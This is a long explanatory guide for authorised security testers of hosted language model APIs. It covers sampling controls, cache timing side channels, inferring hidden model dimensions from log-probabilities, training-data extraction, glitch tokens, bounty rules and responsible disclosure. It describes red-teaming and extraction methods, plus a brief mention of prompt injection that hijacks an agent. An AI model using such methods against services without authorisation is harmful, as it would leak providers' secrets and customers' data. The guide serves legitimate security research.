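# Background knowledge that helps security testers find weaknesses in hosted language model services

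## What a hosted language model service consists of and what a tester can see

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The biggest models need so much hardware that most users rent them as a hosted service. A customer's program sends text over the internet through a programming interface (API) to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the provider sends back an answer. The provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, on its own machines. It usually keeps its training text, filters and server layout private as well.

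Testers look for weaknesses in such services with the provider's permission or under a published research policy. Most of them see only what any paying customer sees. But nearly all of today's models share a basic construction, which testers can learn from textbooks, research papers and freely downloadable models. Those who know it can often work out what is happening behind the API from small details, such as a token count or a delay.

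### One request from start to finish

A typical request passes through ten steps. Providers differ in the details and rarely publish them all, so the order here is only the usual one.

1. Account check. The service looks up the key that came with the request, and with it which models the account may use. Since November 2026 customers of Anthropic can also list the internet addresses from which their keys work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which limits the use of a stolen key.
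2. Input filter. A component separate from the model compares the prompt with the provider's policy and may stop the request there.
3. Tokeniser. This program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
4. Embedding lookup. Each token number points to a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
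5. Transformer layers. A stack of layers updates these lists again and again, mixing in information from the rest of the text. The list at the last position ends up holding what the model uses to predict the next token, and its length is the model's hidden dimension.
6. Output layer. A matrix turns that last list into one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary.
7. Softmax. A short formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
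8. Sampling. The service draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and goes back to the embedding lookup for the next one. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a limit.
9. Output filter. Another check covers the generated text and may withhold it or cut it short.
10. Response. The customer receives the text, a reason for stopping and usage data, meaning the token counts on which the bill rests.

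Some of these steps overlap. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish refusals before any output from refusals partway through an answer, so a check can evidently take effect while the model is still writing. The model may also decline because of its later training, which can look much like a filter from outside. If a service has recently processed the same opening text and kept the result in a prompt cache, it may skip some of the computation in the transformer layers.

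### From scores to words

The steps from the output layer to the sampled token deserve a closer look, because several of the customer's controls act there. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, write the output layer as ℓ = Wh, where h is the model's last internal vector, W the matrix and ℓ the list of logits. For a vocabulary of v tokens, softmax then gives token i the probability

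p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / (exp(ℓ_1) + exp(ℓ_2) + … + exp(ℓ_v)).

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Nice". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the third column below. Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before softmax. Logit bias is a number that the service adds to the logits of tokens the customer names. The remaining columns show the effect of each on the same three logits.

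| Token | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Bias of +2 on "Nice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.422 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.155 |
| Nice | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.422 |

A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely to be chosen, and a high one spreads the choice more evenly across the tokens. Another common setting, top_p, removes the least likely tokens before one is chosen. At a top_p of 0.9, only "Paris" and "Lyon" would remain here, since together they hold 0.91 of the probability. "Nice" would then never appear, however often the tester asked, although the model gives it a 9 per cent chance. A token's absence from the text is therefore poor evidence about the model's scores.

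Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities. In the example these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are 1 apart, as the logits are. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a customer who sees log-probabilities knows the logits up to one unknown constant, which is much more than they could learn from the answer's text.

### What customers can see and set in late 2026

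Every customer can see the answer and the token counts, and can measure the response time. Every customer also controls the prompt and can cap the length of the answer. Providers differ in what else they let customers see and control, and this has changed a lot recently.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's two main text interfaces, lists the most controls. It documents a temperature between 0 and 2, top_p, a logit bias between −100 and 100, and log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The usage data include the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache and the number of tokens the model used for reasoning before it answered. Customers can also request moderation results for the prompt and the answer.

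Users of the newest models probably get less than this. OpenAI warns on the same page that parameter support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An unofficial summary from March 2026, mixaill76's *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, lists temperature as unsupported on o1, o3, o4-mini and gpt-5. A reseller's page, CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, reports that OpenAI advises developers to remove temperature, top_p and the top log-probabilities when they move to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. Neither page is OpenAI's own, so it is safest for a tester to send the model one harmless request and see whether the setting works. Astra customers can adjust the amount of reasoning, for which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels from low to max.

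Google has said more explicitly that, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. The change applies to all later Gemini models, and Google plans to return an error for these settings in future generations. That should cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on 13 October.

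A setting that is silently ignored can mislead a tester more than one that is rejected. If a tester sets the temperature to 0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash to get repeatable answers, the default of 1.0 given in Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* still applies, and no warning appears. The tester may then mistake ordinary randomness for a change in the model. An error message makes the problem visible, and Anthropic mostly chose that approach. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, each of the three sampling settings can return an error. Anthropic had made the change earlier in larger Claude models. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, lists the removal of these settings among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7.

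Log-probabilities are available even less consistently. Google's March 2026 request format for its cloud platform has fields for them, but according to the documentation of the software library Pydantic, they are available only on that platform and only when the answer is not streamed. Anthropic's release notes for October and November 2026 don't announce log-probabilities, but this is weak evidence that its service lacks them, because release notes only record changes.

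Providers are reporting fewer of these numbers from inside the model but more about the service around it. Anthropic's API attaches a category to some refusals. On request, its cache diagnostics feature also reports why a prompt failed to match the cached version of an earlier one. A separate endpoint counts the tokens in a prompt without running the model. OpenAI, however, has deprecated the "system fingerprint", a label that let customers notice changes to the system running a model, and the seed setting, which made answers more repeatable.

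Some methods in research from 2023 or 2024 rely on logit bias or log-probabilities, which a model released this autumn may not offer. These methods can still be useful on older models that remain on sale with their old controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, still accepts a non-default temperature.

### Levels of access

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how much access the attacker needs. Anyone can type into an application built on a model. Fewer people have an API key, which lets them use the API parameters behind the application. Both groups have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights or the model's internal states. Attacks on the weights, the tokeniser or the training data need access that Verma and colleagues expect mainly insiders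 and state agencies to have.

Their scheme counts log-probabilities as part of black-box access, which is reasonable as a definition, but in practice a customer who gets them has a large advantage over one who gets only text. In the example above, "Nice" has a probability of 0.09. A tester who sees only text would have to ask the same question about 820 times and count how often "Nice" appears to estimate that probability to within about one percentage point (one standard error). A single reply with log-probabilities gives the value to several decimal places.

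Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 how many requests it would take to close this gap. They considered a service like gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five log-probabilities per reply. Recovering the probabilities of the whole vocabulary for one prompt would take roughly 20,000 requests. An earlier method that didn't use log-probabilities would need about 800,000. Both figures assume that the service accepts a logit bias, so they describe the interfaces of that period and may not apply to current ones.

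A tester who has a model's weights has little left to infer about the model, because they can look up the hidden dimension in a configuration file, read the embedding table row by row and watch the internal vectors change from layer to layer. Hosted services withhold the weights by design, but testers can practice on the many other models that are free to download. Finlayson and colleagues ran their measurement on models of known size before trying it on gpt-3.5-turbo. It gave the right number each time, which made the gpt-3.5-turbo result much more trustworthy than it would have been without the check.

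### What counts as a weakness

Odd behaviour is a weakness only if someone loses something because of it. Language models often produce odd text, and most of it harms nobody. In a hosted service, five main groups can lose something.

The provider may lose confidential information about its model. Finlayson and colleagues spent under 1,000 dollars on ordinary requests to estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of about 4096, a figure OpenAI had kept private. Customers may also lose privacy if they share a prompt cache, because one company could infer from an unusually fast reply that another has recently sent the same opening text. People whose writing is in the training data can be affected too, though many of them have never used the service. For example, a model might reproduce a private person's telephone number from a web page it was trained on.

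Weaknesses can also make answers or bills incorrect. A rare token can make the model misread a sentence, and a faulty counter could charge customers for tokens the model never produced. Customers would struggle to notice the overcharge because the usage data include tokens whose text they can't see. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, omits the text of its reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary. Finally, the provider may fail to enforce its policy, as when a filter blocks a forbidden request on one model but a configuration error lets the same request through on another.

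The distinctions between these are not sharp. Verma and colleagues point out that harm depends on the setting, since an invented detail may help a novelist but ruin legal advice. They also note that harm can arise without an attacker. The same leak can hurt one party and help another. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the information they extracted lets customers check which model a provider is serving and notice unannounced updates, and they would rather call it a feature than a bug. A provider that wants to keep its designs secret will disagree. A tester's report is clearer if it names who is harmed, since "information leak" alone doesn't specify this.

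### From hidden fact to visible trace

All the methods in this field rely on each hidden part of the service leaving some trace in its output. Background knowledge lets a tester predict which hidden fact would produce which trace.

| Hidden fact | Why it shows | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokeniser the model uses | The vocabulary fixes how many tokens a text contains | Token counts in the usage data |
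| The hidden dimension | The output layer computes all the scores from one much shorter vector | A regular pattern across many log-probabilities |
| A passage that occurred often in the training text | Training rewarded the model for predicting that passage | A word-for-word continuation |
| Stored computation for the opening of a prompt | The service skips work it has already done | A faster first token, or a count of cached tokens |
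| A filter separate from the model | It can act before the model has written anything | A stop reason or refusal category instead of an ordinary answer |

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it announced that the model's tokeniser produces more tokens for the same text than its predecessor's. Without that announcement, customers would have seen their token counts rise without knowing why. A tester could suspect a new tokeniser, or a longer hidden instruction that the service adds to every prompt and includes in the count. An added instruction raises every count by the same amount, while a new tokeniser raises the counts for long prompts by more than those for short ones. Comparing the increases for a few texts of different lengths would probably show which had happened.

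Other traces are harder to interpret. A slow reply may mean that the cache held nothing useful, but it may equally be due to a busy server, a long stretch of hidden reasoning or a poor connection. Even log-probabilities can vary. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different values for the same request, and they suggested that copies of the model running on different hardware might be the cause. Testers who know how these systems work can list the possible explanations, including the mundane ones. To tell them apart, they need to repeat measurements and compare cases that differ in only one respect.

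## How a test is authorised, designed and reported

A provider may mistake repeated, carefully matched requests for an attack. A tester therefore needs permission before sending them, and a plan for handling anything they reveal.

### Permission and scope

Paying for an API key doesn't give a customer the right to test the service behind it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. It also reports that some researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney during public-interest work. Part of the evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, so it can't show how common suspensions were, and it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred.

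Researchers have asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue a researcher who acts in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account and reinstates the account if it was suspended by mistake. In the United States, the legal promise matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who break technical locks on copyrighted works. In return, researchers would promise to stay within scope, report promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period and stop as soon as they see other people's data.

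Attackers might claim to be researchers to gain these protections. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which a company or court can check afterwards. That works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a provider has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet applicants beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also supports protection from both lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that developers can grant something close to it by contract, without waiting for legislation.

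A company can promise only what it will do itself, so it can't rule out a criminal prosecution or a claim by someone else. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy may not cover people who study a model's biased or unsafe answers. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) for other companies, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne now offers its clients a separate safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it can't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. Adopting it doesn't change which systems researchers may test.

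### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Both companies separate faults in their servers and code from faults in what a model writes. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers infrastructure and code. Researchers send jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its provider's rules, to a separate email address. The company also runs a bounty for its classifier systems. Researchers in the main programme must put their HackerOne name in the header of each request, which helps Anthropic match its records to their reports. The company keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to that wording in 2024, and the wording also falls short of HackerOne's standard.

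Under its November 2025 rules, OpenAI's security bounty pays between 200 and 6,500 dollars for most faults and up to 20,000 for the most serious. It pays nothing for jailbreaks, but its safe harbour covers model-behaviour research that follows the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose the company's proprietary information. A method of measuring a model's hidden dimension would plausibly qualify, although OpenAI doesn't list that example. This programme also excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them. One of those, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, offers 50,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety questions.

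Some weaknesses in this field fit these categories badly. A cache that leaks between customers is clearly a fault in the service, but memorised training text is model output that may include a stranger's address. OpenAI says it may reward academic research on the disclosure of training data "in some very limited cases". A tester who plans such work should write to the provider first and keep the reply, because the published rules don't specify how much text the tester may extract.

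Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through the API or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. Article 92 gives no rights to testers the Commission hasn't appointed.

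### From a hypothesis to a measurement

Once the scope is clear, the tester writes a threat model, which Verma and colleagues define as the risks under evaluation, together with the actions and information available to the adversary. If the adversary is an ordinary customer, for example, the test shouldn't rely on a server log that only the provider's staff can read.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a test that illustrates the remaining steps. The hidden property was whether a service's customers share a prompt cache. If they do, the service should return the first token sooner for a prompt that begins like another customer's recent one. As a control, they used new random prompts, which the cache could not have held. Their null hypothesis was that response times for the two kinds of prompt would differ only by chance, as they should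 in a service without a cache.

The researchers took 250 timings in each condition and mixed the two conditions in random order. If they had timed all the control prompts in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, heavy afternoon traffic could have hidden a real effect, or light traffic could have produced a false one. They also used their own accounts for both customers, so the test didn't need to involve a stranger's prompt. OpenAI's bounty rules require the same precaution.

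To compare the groups, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time t, it takes the share of replies that arrived within t in each group, and it then finds the largest gap D between the two shares. With 250 timings per group, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of at least D in the predicted direction is roughly

p ≈ exp(−250 × D²).

A gap of 11 percentage points would be significant at the customary 5 per cent threshold. Gu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.00000001, which requires a gap of at least 27 points, and made it stricter when they ran several tests on one service. They were checking 17 providers, and even if none had cached anything, a 5 per cent threshold would have given a 58 per cent chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

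With a strict threshold, the test misses small effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, reports cached tokens in its usage data, so Gu and colleagues knew that its cache was working, but they couldn't detect it from response times. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a service has no cache. Their positive results are more convincing, partly because the test also gave the right answer on two models whose providers had documented how widely they shared the cache.

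A very small p-value can mislead because it shows that two groups differ but not why. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) alternated control and test requests so that each pair ran under similar conditions. On the provider Groq, the timing difference passed the threshold of 0.00000001, but the requests meant to hit the cache were slower on average, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. Fahey could tell that Groq's cache was working only because the usage data included a count of cached tokens. Predicting two separate signs of the same hidden property helps, since ordinary delays are unlikely to produce both.

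### Published guidance for testers

Testers can also draw on general guidance from two American organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, wrote its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) mainly for organisations that manage the risks of their own systems. The profile recommends adversarial testing as one of many measures and notes that the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, wrote its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) for the people who run the tests. The guide covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the finished system in use.

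The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It is most useful for planning and reporting, because it lets two testers who find the same kind of fault use the same name for it. A tester could combine it with the NIST and OWASP documents, using NIST's for the reasons to test, OWASP's for the parts of the system to cover and ATLAS for the vocabulary. The tester has to use statistics to work out how many requests to send.

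### How many trials are enough

Because of random sampling, the same prompt can produce a fault on one occasion and a good answer on the next. If a fault appears in a share p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A tester needs 299 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 per cent of requests. The table shows how quickly this number grows as faults become rarer.

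| True fault rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 trials | In 100 trials | In 300 trials | In 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If 300 trials produce no fault, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a run of 300 trials without a fault would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A fault with a rate of 0.1 per cent would go undetected in 74 per cent of such tests, and would occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

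The formula assumes independent trials, which hosted services don't guarantee. If the fault comes from one machine in a hundred and the service sends every request in a session to the same machine, then 299 requests in one session have the same 1 per cent chance of finding the fault as a single request. Spreading the trials over different sessions, days and hours reduces the risk of missing a fault in this way. So does varying the wording, provided that the tester reports the results for each wording separately.

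Unannounced changes to a model can invalidate a comparison. If a tester measures one condition on Monday and another on Thursday, and the provider replaces the model on Wednesday, the tester can't tell whether a difference comes from the conditions or the new model. Alternating the conditions protects the comparison, because a change then affects both. It also helps to send a small fixed set of harmless prompts at the start, middle and end, and to record the model name, settings and time of every request. Even so, an old result may be impossible to repeat after an update. Longpre and colleagues listed continued access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need and seldom get from closed services.

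Large samples can also conflict with the provider's rules. Gu and colleagues used up to 34 million prompt tokens in a single test. The cost was only $1.69 to $8.44 on the chat models they checked, but Anthropic forbids testers to use tools that "generate substantial amounts of traffic". It also asks them to exploit a fault no further than is needed to prove it exists. One successful attempt may be enough for that, but reliably estimating how often the fault occurs may take hundreds. The tester can ask the provider to approve a set number of requests in advance, or estimate the rate with a harmless stand-in, such as text they wrote themselves.

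Providers may also set a minimum success rate. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, only if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. Ten successes in 20 attempts are not enough to show this, because the 95 per cent confidence interval is 27 to 73 per cent. Fifteen successes in 20 are narrowly enough, with an interval of 51 to 91 per cent. A fault that appears in 1 per cent of requests would fall far short of the minimum, although it could harm more people than a reliable attack on a rarely used feature.

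### The private report

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the company directly, through a bug bounty, or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). They commonly give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before they publish.

A good report lets the provider's staff reproduce the fault. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the problem, its location, the steps to reproduce it and any plans to publish. For a fault that appears at random, the report should also give the number of attempts and failures, such as "3 failures in 300 requests". Without those figures, an engineer might try the prompt once, get a normal answer and close the case too early.

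Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting channels and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI*. Developers said they need to know the model version and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. The number of questions ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's ATLAS form. Longer forms help the people who sort the reports, but they make people less likely to submit one.

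The same fault often affects several companies, and recipients don't normally pass reports on. Anthropic's policy asks researchers to report separately to each affected organisation. Longpre and colleagues have built a form that can send one report to several recipients, with separate questions for different kinds of fault. Their survey partly argues for that form, but readers can easily confirm the duplicated work it describes from the companies' own instructions. Only three of the 12 channels let reporters stay anonymous, which may matter to someone who fears losing an account.

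### Four disclosures compared

Two studies of memorised text followed the 90-day custom. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages of books from systems run by four companies. In the two caching studies, Gu and colleagues allowed 60 days, and Fahey wrote to the reseller OpenRouter.

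| Study | When the provider heard | Waiting period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | 90 days | The study names no specific repair |
| Gu and colleagues | October 2024 | 60 days, in practice longer | At least five providers made changes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 9 September 2025 | 90 days | Three of four acknowledged the report; the method still worked on some systems afterwards |
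| Fahey | 14 November 2025, with a draft on 12 December | None stated | OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for the code, then did not reply |

The most successful of the four cases concerned cache sharing between customers, a setting that providers can turn off by changing how their servers store data. Several did so within months. Memorised text is harder to remove because it is encoded in the model's weights. The provider must retrain the model, teach it to decline or add a filter that recognises the text, and each of these can fail on some requests. OpenAI similarly excludes model behaviour from its security bounty because such problems are rarely separate bugs that it can fix directly. The four cases suggest that one deadline won't suit every kind of weakness, but they can't prove it, particularly since the providers differed too.

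It can also be hard to tell whether a report led to a repair. Ahmed and colleagues noticed on 29 November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they had tested, was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. Companies routinely retire old models, so the withdrawal may have had nothing to do with the report. In the OpenRouter case, Fahey's measurements ended on 8 December 2025, so they can't show whether OpenRouter has changed anything since. The company may have worked on the problem without telling Fahey.

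Waiting to report a fault also carries a risk, because other people may find it. Nasr and colleagues discovered theirs on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI 50 days later. By early August, several independent researchers had noticed the same odd behaviour, though they hadn't realised that the output was training data. A malicious user could have worked that out before OpenAI knew about the fault.

### What to publish and what to withhold

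The case for publishing is strongest when users can protect themselves. Fahey found that OpenRouter customers who supplied their own provider keys no longer shared a cache with strangers. A customer with confidential prompts could make that change without waiting for OpenRouter, but only after learning of the problem. The writers whose books Ahmed and colleagues recovered have no such setting to change. Publication can still help them indirectly, because American judges in two copyright cases had noted a lack of evidence that models reproduce substantial parts of protected works.

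The companies' rules leave open what a tester should do if a provider never answers. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else, and sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days but asks researchers to stay silent until it does. However, OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other people's software lists a vendor's failure to act diligently as one of the grounds for disclosure. Outside researchers could reasonably ask for the same right, because without it they may lose the safe harbour that protected their test if they publish after months without a reply.

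While a fault can still be exploited, a report can withhold the exact prompts but name the affected service and the kind of information at risk, describe the controls and sample size, and explain what users can do. Other researchers can't fully check a claim without the prompts, and Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that excessive caution makes research harder to reproduce and keeps findings within small circles of acquaintances. One compromise is to give the complete record to the provider and an independent coordinator, then release it publicly after the repair.

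Some material should stay private even when findings are published. If a test has exposed a stranger's telephone number, printing it as evidence repeats the harm, and OpenAI's rules require the tester to delete it. Ahmed and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with copyrighted books. They released full comparisons between a model's output and the original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain, and gave measurements for the rest.

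## What knowledge of tokenisers reveals

Providers keep most of a language model private, but many publish its tokeniser so that customers can predict what a text will cost. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have all done so, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025). A tester who has the file can study every entry in the vocabulary without sending any requests. Some entries suggest which strings the model probably misreads, and others suggest which websites the provider collected text from. Customers can also use the file to partly check their bills.

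### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a body of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

Suppose the text consists of "hat" 4 times, "that" 6 times, "chat" 3 times and "ham" twice. The letters h and a are neighbours in all 15 words, so BPE joins them first. The table shows this merge and the next four.

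| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New entry | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + a | 15 | ha | ha·t, t·ha·t, c·ha·t, ha·m |
| 2 | ha + t | 13 | hat | hat, t·hat, c·hat, ha·m |
| 3 | t + hat | 6 | that | hat, that, c·hat, ha·m |
| 4 | c + hat | 3 | chat | hat, that, chat, ha·m |
| 5 | ha + m | 2 | ham | hat, that, chat, ham |

The vocabulary now contains the five letters and the five merged tokens, ten entries in all. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "hatch", which wasn't in the original text, becomes hat, c and h.

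BPE keeps every entry it creates. By the end of the example, longer entries cover every occurrence of "ha", so no word uses it, but it stays in the vocabulary. Commercial tokenisers, with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, contain many unused entries like this one.

### Several token sequences for one text

The ten entries allow four ways of writing "chat": as one token, as c·hat, as c·ha·t or as four single letters. All four turn back into the same word. The tokeniser always produces the first, which researchers call the canonical tokenisation.

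The model receives different numbers for each version of the text, so it may respond differently. A content filter with its own tokeniser may divide the text in yet another way. A small edit by the customer can have a large effect, since adding a space before a word often changes the tokens that follow.

Models can also produce non-canonical sequences themselves. A model could output "chat" as a single token or as "c" followed by "hat", so a customer could be billed for one token or two for the same text.

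### Entries the model hardly saw in training

A developer usually builds the tokeniser first, from a relatively small body of text, and then trains the model on a much larger one. If a string is common in the tokeniser's text but rare in the model's, it gets its own vocabulary entry but almost no training. When a prompt contains one of these under-trained tokens, the model may misread it, replace it with another word or produce garbled text.

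Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several such entries in the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for writing program code, to their origin. They could do this because the model's developers had published the text used to build the tokeniser. Several long entries came from a single document that demonstrated very long variable names in Java. Swiss German words such as "Ostschwizertütsch" came from another file, a list of solutions to a word game. BPE counts occurrences without checking how many documents they come from, so one repetitive file can be enough to create an entry.

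Land and Bartolo searched for under-trained tokens by examining the model's weights, without needing the training text. A token's input embedding receives useful updates only when the token appears in training. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that its token is under-trained. For models that use one table for both input and output, the researchers compared each embedding's direction with that of entries known to be unused.

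The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each vocabulary, using prompts that repeated a token in a way that would make any ordinary token almost certain to come next. They counted a suspect token as confirmed if the model's probability for it stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt.

The researchers could check the method on OLMo because its training data is public. The embedding measures closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. When the researchers ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. Testing only the 2 per cent they had picked out from the weights would have found 175 of these, missing about 8 per cent of the failures.

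Across the models they examined, confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The results also support the explanation that mismatched text is to blame:

| Model | Origin of its tokeniser | Share of suspects confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 20% |
| Phi-2 | Reused from GPT-2 | 10% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 1% |
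| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 18% |

" SolidGoldMagikarp", the entry that gave the study its title, was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three share a vocabulary. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, both tokenisers caused more problems in the models that reused them.

### Testing models whose weights are private

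Nobody outside the provider can measure a hosted model's embeddings, so Land and Bartolo used open models as a guide. Several of these use OpenAI's published tokeniser or an extended version of it, so their under-trained tokens were likely to be under-trained in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too. Land and Bartolo asked the hosted models to repeat the strings for these tokens exactly. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them, and some then failed to distinguish their wrong answer from the original.

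The researchers had less information about Anthropic's models. They found a tokeniser for Claude 2 in Anthropic's developer software and searched it for long entries contained in longer ones, the same kind of leftover as "ha". Some of these strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 family. A comment in Anthropic's code indicated that the old tokeniser wasn't accurate for Claude 3, which fits that result.

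A model's failure to repeat certain strings can also reveal where it came from. A leaked early version had suggested that Mistral might have derived its "medium" model from Meta's Llama 2. The hosted model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This is good evidence of a shared tokeniser but weaker evidence of shared weights, because developers often reuse a tokeniser for a model they train from scratch.

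All these hosted models date from 2024 or earlier, and lists of strings go out of date when a provider changes its tokeniser. The reasoning behind the lists carries over to a new tokeniser better than the lists themselves. A tester can look for leftover or odd strings in the current vocabulary and try them alongside ordinary words of similar length.

### Failure rates in recent open models

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported far higher failure rates. One of its examples is the single token "fortawesome". Given "fort awesome" with a space, a model correctly described a library of icons, but without the space it described a game about building forts. Strings like this occur in product names and program code, so an ordinary user could trigger the fault by accident.

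One study tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models. Each model had to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters, and an entry that failed any of these tasks counted as a glitch token. By this standard, 17.17 per cent of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B were glitch tokens.

These figures are much higher than the share of under-trained tokens. A language model receives a token as one number and doesn't see its letters, so it may misspell a word that it has read millions of times and understands perfectly well. The choice of test matters a great deal:

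| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat the entry | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count it | 17.2% | 11.9% |

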